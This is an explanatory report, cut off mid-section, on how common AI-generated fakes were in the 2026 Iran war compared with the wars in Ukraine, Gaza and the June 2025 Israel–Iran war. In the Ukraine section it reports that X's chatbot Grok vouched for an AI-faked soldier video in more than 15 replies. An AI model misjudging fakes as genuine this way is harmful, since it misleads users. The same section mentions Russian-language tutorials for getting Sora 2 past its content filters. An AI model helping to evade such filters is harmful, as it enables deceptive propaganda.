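# AI fakes in the 2026 Iran war compared with the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran in 2025

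## What did researchers say about AI fakes in the 2026 Iran war, and what would make it true?

The 2026 Iran war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched air strikes across Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel, US bases and several Gulf states, and blocked trade through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. False images and videos of the fighting spread on social media from the first weekend. Many were made with generative AI, software that produces pictures, video or sound from a short written instruction. Within days, researchers and journalists were saying that no earlier war had brought so many AI fakes. Whether they were right depends on what they meant by "many", and most of them gave no count.

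### The four wars

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The CNN fact-checker Dale (2026) pointed out in *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops* that high-quality AI video made to order was not readily available then.

The Gaza war began on 7 October 2023, when the Palestinian group Hamas attacked Israel. Iran and Israel also struck each other directly during that war, and an Iranian missile attack in October 2024 prompted a new round of false videos.

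The June 2025 war lasted twelve days. Israel attacked Iranian missile factories, nuclear facilities and senior officers on 13 June, and Iran fired back. The United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and a ceasefire ended the fighting on 24 June.

The 2026 war, by contrast, has not ended. Pakistan mediated a ceasefire that took effect on 8 April, but talks in Islamabad failed a few days later, and the United States imposed a naval blockade on Iran. The two countries signed a memorandum to end the war on 17 June, but the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships. Days of talks with Qatari mediators ended without a breakthrough around the start of November, according to Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue as talks end* (2026). In early December, negotiations were still stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though far less intensely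 than in the first weeks, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The statements about record numbers of AI fakes come mostly from March, so they cover the most violent few weeks of a war that has run for more than nine months.

### Who said it, and what exactly they said

The earliest version of the claim is also the most careful. Shayan Sardarizadeh, a journalist at BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking unit, was posting daily threads of debunked war clips. Early on 4 March, the fifth day of the war, he wrote that it "might have already broken the record" for the number of AI images and videos to go viral in one conflict. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*, a round-up by the verification network of Europe's public broadcasters, quotes him. His claim covered only AI material that went viral. He did not say that AI fakes outnumbered old footage with false captions, and he gave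 no figure for this war or the previous record holder. Five days later, TechBriefly left out the "might" in its headline, *BBC Verify U.S.-Iran conflict sees record-breaking deepfake content* (2026).

About a week into the war, BBC Verify published a longer report by Thomas Copeland, *AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech*, which attributed to experts the view that the wave of AI misinformation was unprecedented. One of those experts, Timothy Graham, who studies digital media at the Queensland University of Technology, called the scale "truly alarming", but he compared only the effort involved, saying that footage that once took a professional production team now takes minutes. Henry Ajder, a specialist in generative AI, did use the word "unprecedented", but for the number of tools on offer. Faster production and more tools are good reasons to expect more fakes, but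 neither shows how many there were.

The broadest wording came from the French news agency AFP (2026), which reported on 15 March that an avalanche of AI visuals was "dwarfing anything seen in previous conflicts" and attributed this to "researchers". Another version of the article, titled *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*, uses "eclipsing" instead of "dwarfing". Neither version gives a figure or names a researcher for this claim. The researchers AFP quoted later in the article mostly discussed whether X's new rule on unlabelled AI war videos would work. Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies disinformation, said in March 2026 that the feeds he monitors were "still flooded", without comparing them with those of 2022 or 2023.

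*Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online* (Thompson and Cardia, 2026) reported that The New York Times had identified more than 110 distinct AI fakes in two weeks. According to a summary in The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*, the media researcher Marc Owen Jones of Northwestern University said the fakes were meant to exaggerate Iran's military strength and make the war look more devastating for America's allies than it was. Jones's judgement is about the fakes' purpose, and the Times count covers only one war, so it can't establish a record without a matching count for another.

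Asked on a podcast whether the current level of AI-generated video was new, Sofia Rubinson, senior editor at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, replied "I definitely think so", iAfrica reported. *'Narrative war'* (Chopra, 2026), an AFP report of 4 March, had earlier cited NewsGuard's total of more than 21.9 million views on X for fabricated visuals that made Iran look more menacing than the evidence did. That total measures audience rather than the volume of AI video Rubinson was asked about. It may well also include views of video-game clips, because the report introduces it straight after describing both those and AI images.

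Hany Farid, a digital forensics professor at Berkeley, came closest to comparing fakes over time. He told Dale that ten years ago there would be "one or two fake things out there" and now there are hundreds. But his baseline is roughly 2016, before any of the three earlier wars.

These impressions surely deserve some weight, since people who debunk war footage every day would probably notice a large jump before anyone had tabulated it. But the same kind of landmark gets announced repeatedly. In June 2025 Emmanuelle Saliba of the forensics company Get Real Labs was already calling the twelve-day war the "first time we've seen generative AI be used at scale during a conflict", in a remark relayed by PolitiFact. Nine months later anlen and Alimardani (2026), in *How AI content detection is being weaponized in the Iran war*, suggested that people may remember the 2026 war as the first in which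 AI overwhelmed the information environment. Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* called it perhaps the first in which generative AI "played a key role". All three claims can be true, because nobody has said how much AI use counts as "at scale", "overwhelmed" or "key".

### Three kinds of false footage

An AI fake is an image, video or sound recording that someone made or altered with generative AI and passed off as a record of a real event. On the first day of the 2026 war, Iranian drones and missiles really did hit the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet in Bahrain. The next day a satellite picture of extensive damage there began to spread, shared on X by The Tehran Times, a newspaper with links to the Iranian state. BBC Verify found three parked vehicles in exactly the same positions as in a public satellite image from February 2025. It also ran the picture through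 Google's detector for SynthID, an invisible watermark that marks content made or edited with Google's AI tools, and the detector found the mark. (A missing mark would have proved nothing, as the British fact-checkers at Full Fact noted in *AI images, old videos and false viral claims* (2026).)

So a fake can start from a genuine picture, or be mostly genuine. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video addressing Iranians in Farsi, a language he doesn't speak. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE found that the images were real but the voice was AI-generated. Iran's Lego-style animated war videos are AI propaganda, but they fall outside the definition because they don't pose as footage.

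Recycled footage is real material from another time or place, presented as showing the current war. On 12 August 2015 a warehouse for hazardous goods exploded in the Chinese port of Tianjin, and an American living nearby filmed it. Full Fact found that a 2022 Facebook post presented the clip as a fire from a Russian air strike. In October 2024 the clip was shared as an Iranian attack on Tel Aviv. *Old Video Of Explosion In China Shared As Iran's Nuclear Attack* (Chowdhury, 2025) reports that footage of the blast circulated during the June 2025 war as an Iranian nuclear strike on Israel. In March 2026 Full Fact found the clip being presented as Tel Aviv again. Full Fact's *Old clip of warehouse explosion in China shared as US airstrike* describes another post, which placed the explosion in the Iranian city of Bushehr and attributed it to the US Air Force. Footage of the explosion has now been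 misrepresented in all four wars, and as attacks by both sides in the latest one, without any use of AI.

Video-game footage is a scene from a combat game presented as real fighting. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, reposted a clip from War Thunder with the comment "Bye bye". TechBriefly reported that he deleted it after a Community Note identified the game. Volunteers on X write these notes to correct posts, and a note appears under a post if raters with differing views find it helpful.

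### Four things "scale" can mean

One AI fake that BBC Verify tracked in the first week was a video of missiles striking Tel Aviv, with explosions on the soundtrack. It appeared in more than 300 posts, which users shared tens of thousands of times. There are at least four ways to judge how big that is.

A count of **distinct fakes**, such as the New York Times figure of 110, includes each fake once, however far it spread. To compare wars this way, someone would need a catalogue for each, built with similar effort over the same number of days and with the same rule for whether near-copies, such as a cropped version or a still from the video, count as separate fakes. Effort matters because a larger team with better detectors will find more fakes even if the supply hasn't changed.

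**Posts.** A count of posts would include the same clip more than 300 times. Comparing the wars this way would require searching for copies on the same platforms in each war. The search would still miss private messaging apps, where The New York Times (2026) noted that the fakes had collected countless more views.

BBC Verify gave shares for the Tel Aviv clip but no view count. Schonauer (2026), in *A.I. Videos Distort Damage From Iranian Strikes*, cites a New York Times report of 20 million views for a fake video of missiles raining on Tel Aviv. It may be the same clip, but the two descriptions are too brief to tell. Shares can't safely be converted into views either. One Facebook post of the Tianjin explosion, which Tabassum examined for the Bangladeshi fact-checkers Dismislab, had 446 shares and more than 125,000 views. That is about 280 views per share, but there is no reason to think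 the ratio holds for another post on another platform.

Totals for the whole war are even less precise. BBC Verify put the views of the AI fakes it had examined in the hundreds of millions after about a week. Dale wrote of tens of millions after nearly two weeks, and The New York Times of "millions". These totals don't strictly contradict each other, since each newsroom counted a different set of fakes, but they show that a total on its own is of little use. A few popular fakes can also account for most of the views. BBC Verify reported tens of millions of views for a single fake of Dubai's Burj Khalifa tower in flames. The fakes in a war with few of them could therefore get more views than those in a war with many. A fair comparison would need view counts from the same platforms, taken the same length of time after posting, for sets of fakes chosen in the same way.

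**Share of all false content.** This is the only one of the four that requires counting false content not made with AI. By 13 March, Full Fact had identified at least 15 videos with false captions and eight AI images about the conflict. AI made up 35% of those 23 items, and recycled footage was more common even while AI was being widely discussed. The sample is small and limited to viral posts chosen by one British organisation, so the percentage is only a rough guide.

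A larger sample also shows a high count but a small share. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* used public Community Notes data and found that more than 5,000 notes had referred to AI-generated content since the war began. Such notes had reached their highest level since AI tools became widely available, but they made up only 7–8% of all notes on X. Some of them will have flagged real footage that a volunteer mistook for AI. The search terms also included "bot" and "bots", which would catch complaints about automated accounts.

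The choice of unit also affects how many times a single clip is counted. The Tel Aviv video counts once in a catalogue of fakes. In a tally of fact-checks (published articles that each examine one claim, image or video), it counts once for each team that wrote about it. In a tally of Community Notes, it counts once for each note attached to a copy.

The number of AI fakes can rise while their share of all false items stays the same. Suppose one war brings 100 AI fakes and 900 pieces of recycled footage, and the next brings 200 and 1,800. The number of AI fakes has doubled to a record, but their share is 10% both times. To support a claim about share, a researcher has to sort all the false items in a comparable sample from each war, including recycled clips. The Reuters Institute made roughly this kind of claim when it wrote that misinformation early in the Israel–Hamas war relied more on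 recycled or miscaptioned footage. AFP's "avalanche" could refer to any of the four measures. Sardarizadeh's sentence combines two of them, distinct fakes and views. To test it, a researcher would have to set a threshold for "viral", such as a million views, and count the AI fakes that passed it in 2026, in June 2025 and in the earlier wars.

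## What did fakes look like in the Ukraine and Gaza wars?

In the first months of the Ukraine war, there were few enough AI fakes for researchers to go through them one at a time. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (Twomey, Ching and colleagues, 2023) gives a timeline of the first four months and describes five main cases, several of which weren't AI fakes. The Gaza war began about a year and a half later, when almost anyone could make a realistic picture from a sentence of text. Fact-checkers still found mostly old footage, though many observers had expected a large number of AI fakes.

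### Ukraine in 2022

Most of the false material in the first days of Russia's 2022 invasion was recycled footage from earlier fighting in Ukraine, where Russian-backed forces had been at war with the government since 2014. Video-game footage appeared on the second day. A clip from the flight simulator Digital Combat Simulator, which Ukraine's defence ministry tweeted, circulated as proof of the "Ghost of Kyiv", a heroic fighter pilot who turned out to be a myth.

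Deepfakes came next. These are videos or recordings in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they never did. In early March, a Reddit user posted a video of Vladimir Putin announcing peace and said it was fake. Another version reached Twitter on 18 March. The deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering appeared the same week.

In June the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna said they had each held a video call with a fake mayor of Kyiv, and news reports called the impostor a deepfake. Twomey and colleagues think the callers more likely stitched together clips from a real interview or altered only the lips. Two Russian comedians with a history of such pranks claimed responsibility but didn't explain how they had done it, so it is unclear whether this was a deepfake.

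That June, Matyáš Boháček and Hany Farid published software trained on Zelensky's gestures and facial movements, from more than eight hours of genuine video, to tell him from an imitation. The summary of their paper, *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022), mentions only "at least one example" from the war, though they had good reason to stress how common such imitations were.

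Nobody seems to have counted AI fakes separately at this stage, but the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded body, did count fact-checks. Every month the fact-checking organisations in its network report how many articles they published and on which topics. In March 2022, 20 organisations published 1,620 articles, and 959 of them (59%) concerned Ukraine, according to EDMO's *A Ukraine-related disinformation tsunami hit Europe in March* (2022). No topic had reached such a share before. In April 2022 the share was 43%, according to EDMO's *Disinformation about Israel/Hamas conflict flooded the EU in October* (2023).

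These percentages measure the share of the fact-checkers' articles that dealt with Ukraine, whether an article was about a clip from 2014 or a deepfake. There seems to be no AI share for either month, so EDMO's figures can't show directly how common AI fakes were when the war began. As a rough guess, if each of the 20 organisations had published one article on the Zelensky video and one on the Putin video, those 40 articles would have been about 4% of the 959. The true figure was probably lower, though it could have been higher if other AI fakes circulated that nobody remembers.

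### The Zelensky surrender video

Ukraine's government had warned citizens in early March to expect deepfakes of Zelensky announcing a surrender, The Decoder reported. The country's military intelligence agency also released a video about how hostile states could use such fakes to spread panic.

On 16 March hackers broke into the systems of Ukraine 24, a national television channel, and changed the scrolling text under a live news broadcast. The new text, supposedly from Zelensky, told Ukrainians to stop fighting and give up their weapons. It also said that he had tried to take the Donbas region, failed and fled Kyiv, according to *Russian War Report* (2022) by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. In a statement quoted in Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022), the channel said that "enemy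 hackers" had also broken into the news website Segodnya.

The video ran for about a minute and showed Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. A pro-Kremlin channel on the messaging app Telegram reported that hackers had put it on Ukrainian websites, and shared the file. According to the file's metadata, someone had created it that same day, two hours before the upload. Users of VKontakte, a Russian social network similar to Facebook, then spread both the video and the text from the broadcast. (Twomey and colleagues date the hack to 14 March, but the reports from the time and the metadata both point to the 16th.)

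The hackers' placement of the video was much more convincing than the video itself. People usually judge whether to trust a clip by where they found it, as Twomey and colleagues point out, and this one was on a Ukrainian news site while a Ukrainian television channel carried the same message. But Zelensky's head looked glued to his neck, the light on his face didn't match the light on his body, and he spoke with a Russian accent in a slightly echoing voice. The Decoder found only the facial expressions convincing. The BBC's Shayan Sardarizadeh tweeted that the video had to "rank among the worst of all time", as reproduced by Fortune (2022).

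Zelensky replied the same day with a short video, saying that Ukrainians were defending their land and didn't plan to lay down their arms. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed the fake, though Twitter allowed copies that people posted to expose it. Soon even pro-Kremlin Telegram channels were calling the video a fake, while boasting that it had still persuaded some Ukrainian troops to surrender, according to DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024).

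John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a research group that studies digital threats, attributed the deepfake's failure to its poor quality and Zelensky's quick response. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness put more weight on the warnings issued weeks earlier and the quick denial. In Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022), he added that a poor fake could do more harm in places where nobody could challenge it so directly. Few people targeted by a fake can reach as large an audience as a president, and when a fake shows a burning building, there is nobody in it to deny it on camera. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how well other kinds of AI fake would have done in 2022.

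It isn't known who made the video. Media reports blamed the Russian government, but Twomey and colleagues found no significant evidence of its involvement.

They mainly studied how people reacted. They collected 4,869 tweets from the first seven months of 2022 that contained "deepfake" together with "Zelensky", "Ukraine" or "Putin". After removing bare news links, spam, duplicates and languages other than English, German and French, they read and sorted the remaining 1,231. People assessed the technology in 109 places, often complaining about its quality, and many of these comments were about the Zelensky video. In another 36, people treated the news as something they had been expecting, which fits Gregory's point about the warnings.

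More worryingly, users wrongly called genuine material a deepfake 60 times and correctly identified a deepfake only 11 times. Many of the false accusations were about a video of Putin in which a compression fault made his hand seem to pass through a microphone. Some users took this as proof that he was ill or in hiding. In 21 cases, people called the whole war a deepfake.

Some imbalance between the 60 and the 11 was likely however sensible people were, because there were very few deepfakes to identify and an enormous amount of real footage to misjudge. Everyone in the sample was also already talking about deepfakes, so the study can't measure how many people saw the Zelensky video and believed it. And it left out tweets in Ukrainian and Russian, the languages of the people the video was meant to reach or impress. Still, it is good evidence that a handful of well-publicized AI fakes was enough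 to make some people doubt real footage.

### Ukraine from 2023 to 2026

The technology improved during the war. In November 2023 pro-Kremlin sources released three deepfakes of Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's top general, in which he blamed Zelensky for the death of an aide and warned that he might be next. The gestures were still awkward, but DFRLab thought the deepfakes were clearly better than the Zelensky video. Fake voices, rare in the first year, became more common in the second. After gunmen attacked the Crocus City Hall concert venue in Moscow in March 2024, the Russian channel NTV broadcast an interview in which Oleksii Danilov, a senior Ukrainian security official, seemed to gloat about the attack. The makers had combined two real interviews and added an AI-generated voice.

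But DFRLab concluded that, up to April 2024, AI could not outperform older methods. It cited a video in which Ukrainian soldiers seemed to shoot at a woman and child. Investigators found that actors in Ukrainian uniforms had filmed it in Russian-occupied territory. Staging a scene or putting a new caption on an old one was as easy as ever.

That judgement was soon out of date. In early November 2025, while Russian troops were closing in on the eastern city of Pokrovsk, a video circulated in which a young man in Ukrainian uniform cries into the camera and says that he is only 23 and doesn't want to die. It appeared in at least 13 languages on X alone. Maldita.es' *The Ukrainian soldier who cries because he is forced to go* (2025), an analysis by Spanish fact-checkers, counted more than five million views in a few days across 25 posts that showed or discussed the video. A single Hungarian version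 accounted for 1.8 million, according to the Euronews journalists Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025).

The helmet was wrong for the Ukrainian army, and the story was wrong too, because men in Ukraine face compulsory service only from the age of 25. Of the 25 posts, 19 had no visible Community Note, but four of the five with the greatest impact did. The correction therefore reached a larger share of viewers than of posts, unless the notes appeared after most people had watched. In more than 15 replies, X's chatbot Grok said the video was real or treated it as real. In one English reply, it cited the "amateur style" and the TikTok watermark as signs that the video was genuine.

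AFP found dozens of AI videos that month of Ukrainian soldiers weeping or surrendering, with millions of views between them. Prothom Alo's *As Ukraine battles for key city, pro-Russian accounts wage AI war* reports that TikTok deleted the accounts that seemed to be behind them, but one had already gathered more than 300,000 likes. AFP then examined more than 70 accounts that shared such material in German, French, Polish and Slovak. GADMO, EDMO's German-Austrian branch, published the results in *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* (2026).

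AFP's investigators mostly blamed Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. Some of the clips still carried the Sora logo, which is fairly direct evidence. OpenAI hadn't officially launched the tool in Europe, but users found workarounds to access it. Tutorials, many in Russian, explained how to remove the logo and get past the content filters. The investigators also suspected Nano Banana Pro, Google's image tool. Several of the weeping soldiers had the faces of Russian internet personalities, including Alexei Gubanov, a YouTuber in exile, who told his viewers that the man in the clip was "clearly" not him.

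It is less clear who was behind the videos. A NewsGuard analyst would not rule out a coordinated campaign because of the similarities between them, but she said some users may just have wanted to earn money on TikTok. AFP also found TikTok clips, many apparently AI-made, in which supposed Russian soldiers complain about their equipment, so the technique was not only pro-Russian.

*Deepfakes of frontline Ukrainian soldiers aim to undermine morale* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the detection company Sensity had found more than 1,000 similar videos of Ukrainian soldiers by April 2026. The core set that Sensity identified as manipulated with AI contains 60 videos, so the 1,000 is not a count of confirmed AI fakes. Sensity's founder, Francesco Cavalli, said that people used to fear "one fake video of a president", but now there are thousands of clips for smaller audiences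 and none of them has to go viral. Sensity sells AI detection, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. But if Cavalli is right, counting only viral fakes, as Sardarizadeh's claim about the Iran war does, would miss much of what is now happening in Ukraine.

The fakes kept changing after that. Russian soldiers had been sneaking into places Russia didn't hold and filming themselves with a flag to make it look as if those places had fallen. In June 2026, Russian sources began posting large numbers of AI-altered flag videos, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia is integrating AI models into its cognitive warfare campaign against Ukraine*. The fakes in the Ukraine war therefore fall into at least two very different periods, and the second overlaps with the war in Iran.

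### Gaza in October 2023

EDMO's network published 1,576 fact-checks in October 2023, and 573 of them (36%) were about the war between Israel and Hamas. That was the largest share for any topic since the war in Ukraine in April 2022. The main technique was to put misleading captions on old images and videos. AI images turned up "sometimes", but EDMO judged their volume "not particularly relevant" and did not give a number.

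The Indian fact-checking organisation BOOM published 68 fact-checks about the Israel-Gaza war in October 2023. *October Was Rife With Misinformation About The Israel-Gaza War* (Jacob, 2023) reports that 13% of them, or nine, concerned AI-generated images, deepfakes or video-game footage. BOOM had debunked at least seven clips from Arma 3, a military simulation game, including one of a fleet of fighter jets supposedly on its way to bomb Gaza. If each clip had its own fact-check, at most two of the nine, or about 3% of the 68, concerned AI-generated images or deepfakes.

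One of those two was a deepfake of the American model Bella Hadid, who has Palestinian roots and had criticised Israel. In the deepfake, she apologises and declares her support for Israel. The original video, from 2016, shows her talking about living with Lyme disease.

Fact-checkers at the German broadcaster DW reached the same conclusion at the time. Citing experts, DW's *Fact check* (2023) said that "the great flood of AI images has failed to materialize thus far". Its main source was Tommaso Canetta of EDMO, who said there were some examples, but not many compared with the old images and videos. Canetta also edited EDMO's October report, so the two sources reflect one judgement. BOOM's count is separate and covers posts from a different part of the world.

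Walt (2023) disagreed, writing that December in Fortune's *Deepfakes are another front in the Israel-Hamas war* that deepfakes had played "a starring role". Farid's comments to DW suggest a possible defence of that claim. He didn't think the number of fakes was what mattered, because two images could reach hundreds of millions of people. His argument is compatible in principle with BOOM's two fact-checks, but the AI images of the Gaza war whose audience figures are known did not come near that reach.

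The most familiar of these fakes shows a father with his five children in front of a heap of rubble. Hundreds of thousands of people saw it on X and Instagram. One of the man's shoulders is far too high, the hands of two boys merge around his neck, and several hands and feet have the wrong number of fingers or toes. The Soufan Center's *IntelBrief* (2023) noted the same problem with fingers in another picture, of a distraught baby crawling through rubble. Both are pictures of suffering, one of the two main types that Canetta saw.

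The other type exaggerated support for one side. One image shows soldiers waving Israeli flags as they walk down a strangely clean street between bombed houses. A Bulgarian online newspaper used it without noticing that it was AI-generated. A picture of a "tent city" for Israeli refugees included a flag with two Stars of David, according to ADL's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GAI) and the Israel-Hamas war*. Some commenters who thought the camp was real hoped someone would destroy it.

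All of these were still pictures, which is mostly what people could make with the AI tools of 2023. But 81% of the false claims BOOM checked that month, on the war and everything else, spread as videos. Anyone who wanted a convincing video of an air strike had to find an old one or record a video game. This probably explains much of why AI played such a small part.

Some AI images weren't made to deceive anyone. The software company Adobe sold scenes of the war in its stock photo library, labeled as AI-generated. Some websites then published them without the labels, and the European Parliament's research service used one to illustrate a text on the conflict. An older AI fake also resurfaced on TikTok a week into the war. The deepfake from February 2023, in which President Joe Biden announces a military draft, appeared without any context and received more than 200,000 likes.

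A false accusation of AI use may have reached more people than any of these fakes. Netanyahu had shared a photo said to show the charred body of a baby. Jackson Hinkle, an anti-Israeli influencer, claimed that it was AI-generated and posted an online detector's result as proof. His claim received more than 20 million views. When DW's fact-checkers ran the photo through the same detector, it did not classify the image as AI-generated, and neither they nor Farid found any sign of manipulation. Twomey and colleagues found the same error on Twitter in 2022, but with a far smaller audience.

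EDMO's *In November, a clear attempt to drive a wedge* (2023) reports that the AI share of all the network's fact-checks rose to about 4% in November 2023, or 57 of 1,354, "after months of very low percentages". EDMO published 349 fact-checks on Israel and Hamas that month, so AI items made up at most 16% of those. The actual share was lower, because many of the 57 covered other topics, including a fake Zaluzhnyi, migrants at the Finnish border and a former Czech prime minister who seemed to be recommending investments.

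There are descriptions of the growth in 2024 and 2025 but few numbers. Emerson Brooking of DFRLab recalled in MPR News' *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* that much of the early AI material came from Israeli public diplomacy efforts to justify the strikes on Gaza. Iran "also began saturating the space" with AI-generated material in 2024, when it and Israel first exchanged fire. In the same June 2025 report, Farid said that he had mostly seen still images a year earlier, but that there were now full videos with sound effects. By then much of this material was about Iran and Israel, so it is hard to say how much of it belongs to the Gaza war.

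### Why the first weeks are the right comparison

Most of the record claims date from the first weeks of the war in Iran. Comparing those weeks with the whole war in Ukraine since 2022 would be misleading, because both the tools and the public's attention changed so much over that period. EDMO's monthly figures show how attention shifted. The later rows draw on EDMO's *EU-related disinformation peaks in April* (2024), EDMO (2025) and AFP's investigation for GADMO.

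| Month | All fact-checks | On Ukraine | On Gaza or the wider Middle East conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 1,620 | 959 (59%) | – |
| April 2022 | – | 43% | – |
| October 2023 | 1,576 | 121 (8%) | 573 (36%) |
| November 2023 | 1,354 | 72 (5%) | 349 (26%) |
| April 2024 | 1,716 | 167 (10%) | 169 (10%) |
| March 2025 | 1,888 | 303 (16%) | 21 (1%) |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 146 (9%) | – |

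Gaza's share of the fact-checkers' output fell from more than a third to a tenth in six months, although the war was still going on. Ukraine's share fell even further, then partly recovered. An average over a whole war would mix the opening rush, when people are eager for pictures and many are posting, with long quiet stretches.

AI-made content, by contrast, became more common in the network's fact-checks. In December 2025 it was the subject of 252 of them (16%), four times the share of November 2023. The network published fewer than 252 fact-checks on Ukraine that month, so at least 106 of the AI fact-checks must have been about something else. A total of AI fakes for the whole Ukraine war would include soldier videos made with tools that didn't exist when the war began, so it would partly measure how long the war has lasted.

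Calendar months only roughly match the first weeks of each war. March 2022 begins on the sixth day of the invasion, so it leaves out the Ghost of Kyiv. October 2023 contains the first 25 days of the Gaza war, and March 2026 begins on the second day of the Iran war. The network also grew from 20 organisations to 35 between March 2022 and October 2023, so the percentages are safer to compare than the raw numbers.

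EDMO also produced two counts for the war in Ukraine in March 2022 that differ by a factor of about two. Its collection of fact-checks about Ukraine held 473 articles by 17 March, 103 of them from the final week, according to EDMO (2022). Its monthly report counted 959 articles for March, or more than 200 a week. A researcher who took one war's figure from the collection and another's from the monthly reports could create or hide a record by accident.

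The first month of the 2026 Iran war is most fairly compared with 24 February to late March 2022 in Ukraine and 7 October to early November 2023 in Gaza. The Ukraine period includes the Zelensky deepfake but none of the fakes of weeping soldiers.

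## How common were AI fakes in the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran?

In the largest count from the June 2025 war, about one fact-check in five concerned an AI fake. Most of the rest concerned real footage from another time or place. The share of AI fakes was still much higher than in the first month of the Gaza war, when counts found almost no AI images. People who debunked the fakes noticed the change at the time, and some of them called the June conflict the first AI war, about eight months before others said much the same of the 2026 war.

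### The earlier "first AI war"

The phrase comes from Factnameh, a Canada-based fact-checking organisation that covers Iran. Its essay *The First AI War*, on EDMO's website, describes the fighting as the first major conflict in which AI disinformation "operated at scale". EDMO's June report, *Israel-Iran War* (2025), said in its headline that AI content was leading "the charge of false news" for the first time. Later in July, Alimardani and Gregory (2025) wrote in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* that AI had taken disinformation "to an industrial level". They contrasted this with Armenia, Ukraine and Gaza, where they had seen many recycled images, fake live streams and video-game clips. Alimardani later co-wrote the March 2026 article that gave the 2026 war a similar label.

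AI fakes had already become more common by May 2025, when India and Pakistan fought for four days after India fired missiles into Pakistan in response to an attack on tourists in Kashmir. BOOM's *Recycled Footage And AI Fueled Operation Sindoor Disinfo* (2025) counts 69 fact-checks on the conflict, compared with 68 on Gaza in October 2023. BOOM published 13 AI-related fact-checks that month, some of which may not have been about the fighting, so the AI share was at most 19%, compared with at most 3% for Gaza. Old or unrelated material featured in 64% of all BOOM's fact-checks in May. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) also found that recycled images dominated, but one of the most viral fakes it recorded was an AI picture of Rawalpindi's stadium in ruins, which had 9.6 million views on X and no Community Note. RNZ (2025) quotes the Pakistani campaigner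 Nighat Dad on a deepfake so well made that only the dialect of Urdu and some mispronounced words gave it away.

### Ruined cities and downed jets

After Iran fired its first missiles at Israel, videos that seemed to show heavy damage to Tel Aviv and Ben Gurion Airport spread on Facebook, Instagram and X. Chopra, Itthipongmaetee and Nass (2025) report in *Tech-fueled misinformation distorts Iran-Israel fighting* that AFP's fact-checkers traced the clips to a TikTok account that produces AI content. The Tehran Times posted another video, showing a city of rubble from above, under the words "Doomsday in Tel Aviv". Factnameh found that the video came from an Arabic TikTok account specialising in imaginary destruction. The Iranian outlets Fars News, Nour News and Shargh then published a compilation of Tel Aviv "before and after" the war, nearly all of it AI-generated.

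The people who made these clips may not have meant to fool anyone. An AI picture of a huge crater first appeared on an art account before the war began, and others later shared it as the result of an Iranian strike. In such cases the deception starts when someone reposts the picture as news, as happened with Adobe's stock images of Gaza.

The most persistent false story was that Iran had shot down Israeli F-35 fighter jets. Iranian state television showed a photo of the supposed wreckage, but a Star of David was in the wrong place and the grass around the crash site was untouched. Factnameh's detection tool gave a 98% probability that the image was AI-generated, though the visible mistakes are probably better evidence than the score. A second picture showed a crowd around an absurdly large jet half-buried in sand.

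Supporters of the F-35 story also used older methods. Sadeghi, Howard and Lin (2025), in *Iranian State-Affiliated False Claims Tracker*, describe a photo said to show a captured Israeli pilot called "Sarah Ahronot". The photo was from 2021 and showed a Chilean navy lieutenant. A clip of a jet being hit seems to have come from the video game Arma 3. Because this single false claim drew on AI fakes, recycled images and apparently video-game footage, a researcher counting claims would have to choose a category for it. State television withdrew the story on 10 July and blamed a "Zionist psychological operation".

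There were fewer AI fakes in Israel's favour, but Israel's foreign minister posted at least one. On 23 June Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners, and the minister's clip shows a precise explosion blowing the gates open. Forensic analysis suggested that the clip was probably made with AI, perhaps from still images in a 2021 article. Alimardani and Gregory write that it appeared within an hour of the strike and that Sky News and the BBC shared it. The strike was real, and it killed prisoners, people who lived nearby and passers-by.

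Experts didn't always agree on what was fake. Iranian state media released a video of an Israeli strike on a street in Tajrish, in northern Tehran. Specialists working with the human rights group Witness found signs of generative AI in it, but BBC Verify and Hany Farid found no conclusive evidence of fakery. Nobody disputed that the strike had happened. Whether a count of AI fakes included this video would depend on which experts the researcher consulted.

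According to the Institute for War & Peace Reporting (IWPR), major Israeli broadcasters also aired old videos and AI-generated content from social media during both the 2025 and 2026 wars, and in one case presented flight-simulator footage as the bombing of Iran.

### One fact-check in five

The best evidence on how common the fakes were comes from the Israeli Internet Association, a non-profit that runs Israel's domain registry. Its study, *מיירטים פייקים* ("Intercepting Fakes") (Yasur, Ram and Ring, 2025), analysed 592 fact-checks from 50 organisations in 23 countries. The fact-checks covered the whole war, from 13 to 24 June.

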